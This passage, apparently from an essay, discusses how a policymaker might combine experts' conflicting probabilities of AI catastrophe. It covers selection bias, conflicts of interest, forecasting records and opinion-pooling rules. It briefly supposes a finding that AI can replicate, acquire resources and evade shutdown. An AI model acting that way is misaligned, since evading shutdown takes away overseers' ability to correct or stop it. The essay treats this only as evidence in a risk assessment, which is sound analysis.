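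Membership of a research field is also misleading because people choose their fields. Suppose 1,000 equally able researchers read the same arguments, and 100 conclude that the risk is 20 percent while 900 conclude that it is 1 percent. If 50 of the worried researchers and 10 of the others go into AI safety, the median safety researcher will say 20 percent, although the median for the whole thousand is 1 percent and nobody in the field has learned anything the others don't know. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* raises this issue about a survey of people working in AI safety and governance, who had chosen the work because they were already concerned. Their median estimate for an AI catastrophe was about 10 percent.

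People outside AI safety are also self-selected. Forecasters who become very worried may leave forecasting to work on the problem, so those who remain would be calmer. Researchers who fear advanced AI may refuse to help build it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter AI, and that experts' predicted dates for human-level AI are therefore too early, perhaps by decades.

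Selection also affects who takes part in a study. Karger said that three superforecasters declined to join the 2022 tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. The most worried experts may also have stayed away because they would rather work on the dangers than spend 50 hours forecasting them. If so, the two groups disagree more than the tournament found.

Selection can also affect which arguments get developed. Several organizations pay people to look for ways in which AI could escape human control, while very few people are employed full-time to look for reasons why it won't. A minister who finds more detailed arguments on the worried side should allow for the extra work that went into them. None of this shows that safety researchers are wrong, because some of them became worried by learning more. She could ask them what they believed before they entered the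 field, and what changed.

### Who gains from being believed?

Goldman's example of distorting interests is research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38 percent reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain all of the difference, since companies may prefer to fund studies of their most promising drugs. Still, a favorable study paid for by the manufacturer is weak evidence, while an unfavorable one deserves special attention because the sponsor had reason to hope for a different result.

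AI company staff who warn that their own products could kill everyone seem to be speaking against their employers' interests, like a company study with results unfavorable to the company. Critics reply that the warnings serve the companies, because they make the products sound powerful and could lead to strict rules, which may hurt small competitors more than large ones. That suspicion is reasonable for a chief executive's speech, but it fits Coxon badly, because he gave up his job. It also doesn't fit Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence, because few companies would want to advertise that. However, Hubinger leads an alignment team, so he has a professional interest in people taking alignment seriously.

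The skeptics have interests too. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, so slower development would cost his company a lot of money. LeCun has founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop the kind of system that he says should replace today's language models. If language models led straight to superintelligence, both his forecast and his business would suffer. He dismissed the danger years before he started the company, but at the time he worked for Meta, which also had reasons to welcome that opinion. LeCun's complaint that AI safety people have an agenda therefore applies to him and Huang as well.

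In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a novice should do when all the experts may be biased, and suspects that this is usually the case. Goldman holds that experts' interests justify trusting one side less only when that side's interests are clearly worse. In the AI dispute, financial interests are a good reason to discount particular people, such as executives who call their own products safe, but a poor reason to discount either camp as a whole, because each includes academics and forecasters with little money at stake.

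### What the forecasting records show

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. For example, few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. Forecasts of AI progress can be checked the same way.

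The 2022 tournament allows the most direct comparison. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute checked what probability each group had given to the actual results. Both groups had greatly underestimated AI performance on four measures.

| AI result that occurred | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
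| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The experts did not have this advantage on other subjects. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts were also less accurate than superforecasters about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts had been more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, as one would expect if optimists about a technology tend to enter the field. AI progress exceeded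 even the experts' forecasts.

Later records show the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the figure was already $100 billion in July. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Alpöge and Claude solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

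Todd, a writer, argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so this conclusion favors his view. But he also scored his own forecasts, and reports that he had given such a mathematical result only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He notes too that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth so far, which supports the skeptics' prediction that the economy would absorb AI slowly.

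Worried forecasters have a similarly mixed record. AI Digest surveyed 421 people, most of whom saw a substantial risk of disaster, and Epoch AI helped analyze the results. Their median prediction was that AI would score 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7 percent. But AI companies earned about twice what the respondents expected. The respondents also predicted that 2 percent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 percent did. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

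Famous individuals have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists as failures Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, called an accurate 2025 forecast about AI and mathematics "pure fantasy". The site selects the most publicized predictions and counts those that come true late as misses, so its overall score of one hit in five is weak evidence about experts in general.

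A minister should also check whether forecasters learn from their mistakes. In Wave 8 of LEAP, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Assuming AI that outperforms top professionals in all non-physical work arrives this century, the median superforecaster now expects it by 2047, three years earlier than the median expert does. The superforecasters' past habit of underestimating AI is therefore a reason to discount their 2022 forecasts more heavily than their current ones.

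Both groups may still be too cautious. They predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, a new model reached three hours and six minutes.

### Why these records reveal little about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than inaccurate ones, so the minister cannot settle the disagreement simply by following them.

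This is partly because the questions were poorly suited to the purpose. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen, so individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change. People who expect nothing dramatic will score well on such a test, whether or not they have good reasons. Karger had also warned that the early part of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so people with very different expectations for 2100 may agree about 2025.

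Rare events cause a deeper problem, because even a hundred results may barely separate two forecasters. Suppose one gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance and the other gives each 0.1 percent. If none of the disasters happens, the results favor the second forecaster by odds of only about 2.5 to 1. There will never be a hundred separate chances of an AI catastrophe to score. Goldman's eclipse method fails altogether for extinction by 2100, because people will be able to check the forecast only if extinction has not happened.

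Being right about capability also settles only one part of the question. In the invented example from the first section, the skeptic gave AI a 12 percent chance of becoming capable enough, a 10 percent chance of acting against people, and a 10 percent chance that the safeguards would fail. If she accepted the worried expert's 80 percent for capability and kept her other two answers, her estimate of the risk would rise from 0.12 to 0.8 percent, which is a large increase but still far below 20 percent.

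The minister therefore has good reason to give AI experts, and anyone else who foresaw the recent advances, more weight on how quickly AI will improve. She has no comparable evidence for favoring either group on the rest of the question. She also cannot assume that the truth lies between the two groups, because, as Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, both might be wrong in the same direction.

### Has the expert already taken her colleagues into account?

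An expert's probability may reflect only her own reading of the evidence, or she may have already adjusted it toward her colleagues' views, and many experts don't say which. According to If Anyone Builds It, Hinton's independent assessment of the chance that AI kills everyone is more than 50 percent, well above the 10 to 20 percent he has given in interviews. If the lower figure already allows for colleagues like LeCun who see little danger, a minister who averages it with LeCun's estimate counts LeCun's view twice.

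The effect can be large. The two experts' own impressions, 20 and 0.12 percent, average about 10 percent. If only the worried expert has moved halfway toward the other, the average falls to 5 percent. If only the skeptic has moved halfway, to 10 percent, the average is 15 percent, and the worried expert's impression has received three-quarters of the weight.

Published figures often mix experts' separate impressions with opinions they have adjusted in light of what others think. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction was 6 percent when they answered privately and 3 percent after months of discussion, though news during that time may also have changed some minds. The tournament's reciprocal scoring also gave them a reason to consider one another's views. An adjusted opinion is useful to a minister who can consult only one expert, because it contains some of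 what the others know, but if she wants to combine several experts' opinions herself, she needs their separate impressions.

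## How can opposed probabilities be combined into one?

Suppose a worried expert tells the minister that the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 is 20 percent, and a skeptic tells her it is 0.12 percent. These are the medians of the two groups in the 2023 study. She trusts the two experts equally and wants one number for a cost-benefit analysis. She could average the figures, but the result depends on which average she uses. The arithmetic mean is 10.1 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 1.7 percent.

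### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

A **linear pool** is a weighted arithmetic average of probabilities. If the experts give probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and their weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, the combined probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

With equal weights, that is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.12, or about 10.1 percent.

A **logarithmic pool** is a weighted geometric average of probabilities, rescaled so that the results for all possible outcomes add up to 100 percent. For a yes-or-no event, it is the geometric mean of the odds:

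p / (1 − p) = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)]^w₁ × [p₂ / (1 − p₂)]^w₂ × …

The experts' odds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 832. Multiplying them gives about 1 to 3,330, and the square root of that is 1 to 57.7. This is a probability of 1 in 58.7, or 1.7 percent.

The results differ sixfold because the linear pool measures distance by differences in probability, while the logarithmic pool uses ratios of odds. Replacing the skeptic's 0.12 percent with zero would barely change the linear result. The logarithmic pool gives odds about 14 times lower than the worried expert's and 14 times higher than the skeptic's.

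Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, warn that an average means little if the choice of scale is arbitrary. For example, averaging estimates of an earthquake's severity gives different answers on a linear and a logarithmic scale. The median avoids this problem because the middle estimate is the same on either scale. A few extreme answers also have little effect on it. Francis Galton asked roughly 800 visitors to a country fair to guess the weight of an ox. If a few of them had guessed a million pounds, the median would not have changed.

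The median needs a panel of more than two experts, because two estimates have no middle one. It is also unstable when a panel splits into two camps. Suppose six of eleven experts say 0.12 percent and five say 20 percent. The median is 0.12 percent, but it jumps to 20 percent if one of the six changes their estimate to 20 percent. The same change moves the linear pool only from 9.2 to 11.0 percent and the logarithmic pool from 1.3 to 2.2 percent.

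### How the rules behave

Pooling rules differ in whether the result depends on the order of pooling and updating on new evidence. The incident from the first section triples both experts' odds, raising their estimates to 43 and 0.36 percent. The linear pool of these is 21.6 percent, but if the minister had pooled the original estimates and then updated the result herself, she would have reached 25.1 percent. The logarithmic pool gives 4.9 percent in either order. This independence from order is called external Bayesianity.

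*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) points out that if a rule gives different results depending on whether opinions are pooled before or after updating on new information, people can influence the result by choosing when to release that information. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) gives a legal example. Suppose a company's board is liable for an injury only if its collective probability of harm was high enough. Its liability could then depend on whether the court pools the directors' opinions before or after updating them.

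Unlike the logarithmic pool, the linear pool gives the same total risk when someone merges or divides outcomes. Suppose the worried expert splits her 20 percent into 5 percent for extinction and 15 percent for other existential catastrophes, while the skeptic splits his 0.12 percent into 0.09 and 0.03. Applying the linear pool to each kind of catastrophe and adding the results still gives 10.1 percent. But if the minister applies the logarithmic pool to all three outcomes (extinction, other catastrophe and no catastrophe), the total for catastrophe falls from 1.7 to 1.5 percent, even though neither expert has changed their mind about the total risk.

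The rules also treat very low forecasts differently. If the skeptic says 0 percent, as Jensen Huang does, the linear pool is 10 percent, almost the same as before. The logarithmic pool is zero unless the other expert says 100 percent, in which case it is undefined. The logarithmic pool also depends heavily on exactly how small a nonzero forecast is. One skeptic in the 2023 study ended at 0.0001 percent. Pooled with 20 percent, that figure gives a logarithmic pool of 0.05 percent, about a thirtieth of the earlier result. The forum post *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* favors averaging odds for experts' overall views but recommends excluding badly calibrated outliers first, where possible.

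Sometimes a very low forecast deserves this much influence. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, gives that bed a probability of 0.04 percent and splits the rest equally between the other two. A second expert does the same after looking under the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but the linear pool gives that bed only 49.98 percent, while the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6 percent. The low numbers are valuable here because each comes from an observation that nearly rules out a bed. A skeptic's 0.12 percent for an AI catastrophe comes instead from a long chain of judgments.

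### Why no rule has every good property

Mathematicians have proved that no rule has all of these advantages. Suppose we set three modest requirements. When the experts agree on every probability, the pool should agree with them. The pooled probability of any event should depend only on the probabilities the experts give that event. And updating before pooling should give the same result as updating after. If there are at least three possible outcomes, only linear pools meet the first two requirements, and a linear pool meets the third only if it gives one expert all the weight, which theorists call a dictatorship.

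The logarithmic pool meets all three for a single yes-or-no question. The conflict begins when the minister asks about extinction and other catastrophes separately, or adds any other related question.

One might also want the pool to treat two events as unrelated whenever every expert does, but this property is even harder to keep. Dietrich and List report that no linear, logarithmic or multiplicative rule always has it, apart from dictatorships, which adopt one expert's probabilities. They doubt that a rule always should, because two events may look unrelated in everyone's probabilities by coincidence rather than for any causal reason.

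Pooling may still be useful despite these results, because the importance of each requirement varies from case to case. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no rule suits every purpose. The choice of rule depends largely on why the experts disagree.

### If one expert has the right model

Suppose the minister thinks that one of the experts understands the world correctly and the other does not, but she cannot tell which. The linear pool then follows from the rules of probability:

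P(catastrophe) = P(worried model is right) × 20% + P(skeptical model is right) × 0.12%

This is like tossing a coin to choose between the two experts' urns from the first section. The chance of drawing a red ball is then 10.1 percent, not 1.7 percent, regardless of any argument about odds.

Here, the higher estimate largely determines the result. Even if the minister gives the worried expert's model only a 10 percent chance of being right, the pooled probability is still 2.1 percent. To match the logarithmic pool's 1.7 percent, she would have to lower that chance to 8 percent. The formula assumes that one of the two models is right. If she thinks both could be wrong, she needs a third model with its own weight and estimate.

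The weights should change as outcomes become known. Each expert's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that expert gave to what happened. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) discusses two coins. One person thinks each has a one-third chance of landing heads, the other thinks two-thirds, and both consider the tosses unrelated. With equal weights, the linear pool for heads on the second coin is one-half. If the first coin lands heads, the person who said two-thirds gave that result twice the probability the other did, and so now has two-thirds of the weight. The pool for the second coin rises to 5/9, although neither person has changed their mind about it.

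Easwaran and colleagues count this as a defect, since everyone agreed that the tosses were unrelated. They are right if the minister only wants a compromise between the two opinions. But if she wants to know which person understands the coins, the first toss is evidence she should use. Shifting the weights also removes the earlier discrepancy between updating first and pooling first. The worried expert had considered the incident more likely than the skeptic had, so her weight rises from 50 to 58 percent. The weighted average of the updated estimates is then 25.1 percent, the same as when the estimates are pooled first.

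In the 2023 forecasts, the worried group gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by 2030, and the skeptics gave 20 percent. Now that it has happened, a minister who began with equal weights should give the skeptics two-thirds of the weight, because they thought it twice as likely. The worried group had put the chance of catastrophe in this case at 20 percent, and the skeptics had put it at 0.12 percent. The new weights lower the combined forecast from 10.1 to 6.7 percent.

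A finding by METR or a similar group that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown would have a much larger effect in the other direction. The worried group gave this finding a 25 percent chance and the skeptics gave it 1 percent, so the worried group's weight would rise to 96 percent and the pooled probability to about 24 percent. This is more hopeful than the search for cruxes suggested, because the finding could greatly help an outsider decide which group to believe, even though it would do little to make the groups agree.

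These calculations assume that a side that makes a good forecast about mathematics also deserves more trust about catastrophe. If the minister thinks the two are only loosely connected, she should shift the weights less.

### If both are noisy readings of the same evidence

The minister may instead think that both experts are interpreting the same evidence and each gets it somewhat wrong. If each is as likely to overestimate the odds by a factor of ten as to underestimate them by the same factor, the geometric mean is the natural middle. If the linear pool of 10.1 percent were right, the worried expert's odds would be too high by a factor of about 2, and the skeptic's too low by a factor of 93. It is hard to see why two equally good judges would make such unequal mistakes.

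Dietrich and List likewise consider the logarithmic pool suitable for people who interpret the same information differently. Neyman explains the rule in terms of evidence. When someone updates on evidence, the logarithm of her odds rises or falls by an amount that measures the evidence's strength. So if all the experts start with the same odds, averaging their log-odds gives the opinion of an imaginary expert whose evidence is as strong as the average of theirs.

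Averaging odds suits some kinds of noise but not others. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, consider experts who each observe a number of independent trials and report how often the event occurred. The best estimate is then a weighted average of the reported frequencies (a linear pool), with more weight for experts who saw more trials, since this adds up all the observations. This method would suit engineers reporting how often a component fails, but there is no sample of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency.

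Even when averaging the odds gives the best central estimate, the minister may need a higher number for her decision. Suppose she thinks the right probability is most likely 1.7 percent, but gives a one-in-four chance that it is 20 percent and a one-in-four chance that it is 0.12 percent. Because she is unsure which is right, her overall probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic average of the three, weighted by how likely she thinks each is: 0.25 × 20 + 0.5 × 1.7 + 0.25 × 0.12, or about 5.9 percent.

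### If each expert has separate evidence

Both averages are wrong if the experts know different things. Two doctors who have run different tests and are each 90 percent sure of a diagnosis should usually be more than 90 percent sure once they compare results. In such cases it makes more sense to combine the evidence than to average the conclusions. Easwaran and colleagues propose a **multiplicative rule** that they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others" (a credence is a degree of belief). In its simplest form, it multiplies the experts' odds:

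p = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

Multiplying the odds given by the minister's two experts yields 1 to 3,330, or 0.03 percent. This is lower than either expert's estimate because the simple rule treats 50 percent as neutral. Both estimates are below that, so the rule counts even the worried expert's 20 percent as evidence against catastrophe.

That is a strange way to treat an unprecedented disaster, which few people would consider as likely as not before looking at any evidence. Easwaran and colleagues deal with this kind of problem by dividing out what the experts already had in common. They imagine three friends planning a day at the beach in Southern California, where it is sunny 80 percent of the time. If all three say 80 percent, none of them has learned anything about Saturday's weather, and the answer should stay at 80. The simple rule would turn their forecasts into 98 percent.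 For two experts who share a starting point p₀, the corrected rule is

combined odds = (first expert's odds × second expert's odds) / odds of p₀

Suppose both experts would have said 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, before examining their separate evidence. To reach 20 percent, the worried expert must have found evidence that multiplied her odds by about 25. The skeptic's evidence must have divided his by about 8.4. Together, the two sets of evidence multiply the starting odds by 2.9, which gives a probability of 2.9 percent.

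The result depends heavily on the starting point. If both experts started from 0.01 percent, both have moved up, and the same two estimates combine to 75 percent. The rule therefore needs a starting point, which neither expert's estimate supplies, and the sides in the 2023 study seem to disagree most about where to start.

| Rule, with equal weights | Combined probability | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
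| Linear pool | 10.1% | One expert's model is right |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.7% | Both misread the same evidence by similar factors |
| Multiplicative rule, starting from 1% | 2.9% | Separate evidence and a shared starting point |
| Multiplicative rule, starting from 50% | 0.03% | The same, if catastrophe was at first as likely as not |

According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), laypeople can use Upco to resolve disagreements between experts under some conditions. But the method is dangerous when the experts' evidence overlaps. If jurors judge independently and are each 80 percent reliable, a vote of 10 to 0 is exactly as convincing as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000, because opposing votes cancel out. But a majority of ten among two thousand AI researchers who have read the same essays would be almost no evidence.

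### Extremizing

Experts often share some of their evidence, but each has only part of the total. A common remedy is **extremizing**, which means averaging the forecasts and then moving the result further from the starting point.

Neyman explains the idea with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, with every value equally likely. Two experts forecast the chance that tomorrow's toss will land heads. Each starts at one-half, then sees one toss land heads and raises the forecast to two-thirds. If they both saw the same toss, the right combined forecast is still two-thirds, because they have only one piece of evidence. If they saw different tosses, they have seen two heads between them, and the right combined forecast is three-quarters.

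The experts report the same numbers in both cases, so nobody can tell from the numbers alone how far to extremize. Both kinds of average give two-thirds, which is right if the experts saw the same toss and too low if they saw separate ones. Multiplying the experts' odds of 2 to 1 gives 4 to 1, or 80 percent, which is too high even for separate tosses. The tosses are independent given the coin's bias, but both are evidence about that bias, so the second adds less than the first.

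Extremizing the combined probability from the minister's two experts can raise or lower it, depending on where the experts began. Suppose she extremizes the logarithmic pool, which is 1.7 percent, by a factor of 1.5. This makes its log-odds 1.5 times as far from the experts' starting point. The result falls to 0.23 percent if they began at 50 percent, but rises to 2.2 percent if they began at 1 percent.

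There is little reason to extremize in this dispute. After eight weeks of debate, the two groups share much of their evidence, and extremizing would count it twice. The multiplicative rule fits poorly for the same reason, and because the two groups do not seem to share a starting point.

The choice between the linear and logarithmic pools is closer. The two sides disagree about whether success or failure is the default, which looks more like a difference between two models than a small error in measuring the same thing. That favors the linear pool, and so a figure nearer 10 percent than 2 percent if the minister trusts both sides equally. However, individual forecasts vary widely around each group's median, and the logarithmic pool may be better for combining forecasts within a group.

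### Pooling several linked judgments

The minister will want more than one probability. She may ask about the speed of AI progress, the behavior of AI systems and the quality of safeguards. Pooling the experts' answers to each question separately can produce probabilities that are inconsistent with each other.

In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List describe three economists who each estimate output per worker, the number of workers and a country's total output. Each economist's figures are consistent, since the first two multiply to the third. But taking the median of each quantity, like taking the average, produces inconsistent figures. The median output per worker is €106,000 and the median workforce is 26 million, which implies a total of €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion.

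Votes on yes-or-no questions can be worse, because the majority views can contradict each other. Suppose one climate expert believes that greenhouse gases will pass a certain level, that passing it would melt the Arctic ice, and that the ice will melt. A second accepts only the first claim, and a third only the second. Majorities then believe that the gases will pass the level and that this would melt the ice, but a majority also denies that the ice will melt. In separate work on generalized pooling, Dietrich and List show that requirements that lead to linear pools for probabilities lead to dictatorship for yes-or-no judgments, meaning that the group always adopts one particular expert's judgments. This is one reason to ask experts for probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers.

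Hess and Levine suggest replacing an inconsistent set of probabilities with the nearest consistent set, but which set is nearest depends on how one measures distance. When several experts estimate the probability of the same event, one standard measure gives the geometric mean of the odds, and swapping its two inputs gives the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. The minister therefore still has to choose between the two averages.

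The problem also arises when AI risk is broken into steps. In the first section's invented example, the two experts' estimates average 46 percent for capability, 30 percent for AI acting against people and 30 percent for safeguards failing. Multiplying these averages gives 4.1 percent, but averaging the experts' final estimates gives 10.1 percent.

The difference comes from how the minister should weigh the experts if AI does become capable enough. The worried expert thought this much more likely than the skeptic did (80 percent against 12), so if it happens, her weight should rise from 50 to 87 percent before the minister considers the next step. Averaging each step with equal weights leaves out this change and treats the steps as separate disputes, in which the worried expert could easily be right about capability and the skeptic right about safeguards. The better answer is 10.1 percent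 if whichever expert is right about one step is also right about the other, and 4.1 percent if being right about one is unrelated to being right about the other.

The minister may also want to trust different people on different steps, since AI experts have forecast AI progress better than superforecasters but have no proven advantage on the rest. She cannot simply do this with the probabilities of final outcomes, because they may no longer add up to 100 percent. If she gives the worried expert 80 percent of the weight on extinction and 50 percent on everything else, the pooled probabilities of extinction, other catastrophes and no catastrophe add up to 101.5 percent. She can vary the weights from step to step, because each step has its own probability given the ones before. With three-quarters of the weight on the worried expert for capability and equal weights after that, the risk is 5.7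 percent. But that again assumes that who is right about capability is unrelated to who is right about the later steps.

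## Which ways of combining forecasts have proved accurate?

On theoretical grounds, the minister can justify an estimate of roughly 10 percent or roughly 2 percent, depending on why she thinks the experts disagree. The past accuracy of the competing rules may help her choose. Researchers have applied them to large collections of past forecasts and checked which rule came closest to what happened.

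### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, which discovered superforecasters, won. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The first two years had 199 questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*).

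The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 90 percent gets 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. (Mellers and colleagues use a version that doubles these numbers.)

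*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) compares many formulas for combining forecasts, using answers from the more than 2,000 forecasters in the project's first year. It reports that moving the average further from 50 percent ("extremizing") helped most, with taking the median a close second. Giving more weight to people who did well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge helped least.

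*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) explains why a plain average tends to be too close to 50 percent. One reason is that each forecaster moderates her estimate to allow for her own ignorance, without accounting for what the others know. The other is that probabilities cannot go below zero or above 100 percent. If the right answer is 5 percent, a careless forecaster can easily say 25 percent, but nobody can be more than five points too low, so the errors do not cancel and the average is too high. The median avoids this second problem, and averaging the log-odds arguably does too. If the AI experts' disagreement is random error of this kind, the same argument counts against the linear pool of 10.1 percent.

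Averaging log-odds and then extremizing has produced moderate gains in accuracy. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) found that this method beat several common rules on forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 people. In *Probability aggregation in time-series*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014) used forecasts by 2,365 people on 166 questions. They fitted each method on nine-tenths of the questions and tested it on the rest, rotating until every question had been used for testing. A moving average of the probabilities had an error score of 0.102. A moving average based on log-odds, with extremizing fitted to the data, reduced this by 12 percent to 0.090. Their best model, which also tracked how opinion changed over time, scored 0.082.

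Choosing good forecasters seems to matter more than choosing a formula. In the tournament's second year, superforecasters' individual scores in the first week of a question were 46 percent better than those of untrained people working alone. Superforecasters' forecasts also need less statistical correction. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) analyzed four years of tournament data and found no significant difference between the main statistical rules when superforecasters supplied the probabilities. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) notes that the average of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing.

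*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argues that the tournament's scoring did not always reward honest forecasts. But even if this flaw put the project 10 to 20 percent ahead of its competitors, the project would still have won, because its superforecasters were 35 to 72 percent more accurate than any other team.

The project's method would work very badly on AI catastrophe. Cubing the odds, about as strong an adjustment as Ungar and colleagues used, turns the minister's 10.1 percent into 0.14 percent, almost the skeptic's figure. Later work, including *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, moves forecasts away from a prior probability instead of 50 percent, but the two sides do not share a prior.

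### Forecasting platforms and AI models

A separate test comes from 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts. The average of the probabilities scored 0.138, the median 0.134 and the geometric mean of the odds 0.130, where lower is better. Giving recent forecasts more weight lowered these scores to 0.122, 0.121 and 0.116, a larger improvement than switching from the worst of the three methods to the best. Adding strong extremizing lowered the best score only to 0.115, and it worsened the result on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely. Metaculus forecasters were too cautious in the early years but became less so, so there was less for extremizing to correct.

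The ranking reverses when the forecasters are overconfident. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 AI models to forecast events from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The main test used 94 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search the internet. The plain average did best, followed by the median and then the average of the log-odds.

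| Test | Average of probabilities | Median | Log-odds average | Best method fitted to past results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, 166 questions | 0.102 | not reported | 0.090 (extremized) | 0.082 |
| Metaculus, 847 questions, equal weights | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.130 | not reported |
| 15 AI models, 94 questions | 0.313 | 0.343 | above 0.343 | 0.241 |

Scores in different rows are not comparable, because the questions differ in difficulty. But all three simple averages of the AI models' forecasts scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50 percent every time. Confidently wrong models reduce accuracy more under a rule that gives extreme forecasts extra influence. The result is therefore weak evidence about how to pool the forecasts of competent people, though it suggests that a badly calibrated expert who says 0.12 percent could distort a logarithmic pool.

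Douven's best method was a formula with weights fitted to 160 earlier questions. It gave large weights mainly to models whose mistakes differed from the others', whether or not those models were accurate. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights, so a higher forecast from any of them lowered the combined forecast.

Other recent studies also find that combining forecasts helps more when the forecasters make different mistakes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested combinations of models on 113 Metaculus questions and found that the best combined accurate models whose errors were unrelated. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites work showing that forecasts from the most advanced models can be highly correlated, so choosing the most accurate models does not guarantee the best combination. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three different models became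 more accurate after reviewing one another's forecasts, but copies of the same model did not. These findings give the minister a reason to add a skeptic to a panel of worried researchers, or a worried researcher to a panel of skeptics, before adding another member of the majority.

Panels that combine people and AI have mixed results. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports an experiment in which people forecast more accurately with an AI assistant, even one instructed to be overconfident. But simply averaging human and AI forecasts can reduce accuracy. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a contest to predict how well new ventures would do, in which the best model alone did better than either its combination with the best person or larger groups. However, the organizers could identify the best forecaster only after the results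 came in, and a minister has to choose beforehand. An AI model's forecast of AI catastrophe would also not be fully independent of the human experts' forecasts, since the model has learned from the same essays that they wrote and read.

### Weighting experts by test questions

If some experts are better than others, one could test them first. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the best-known way of doing this, which he set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Engineers and scientists have used his "classical model" to assess risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. It works in five steps:

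1. The analyst writes perhaps ten to twenty test questions from the experts' own field. She knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts do not.
2. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: one that she thinks the true value has a 5 percent chance of falling below, one with a 50 percent chance and one with a 95 percent chance.
3. The analyst scores calibration. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true value below her lowest number, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above her highest. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
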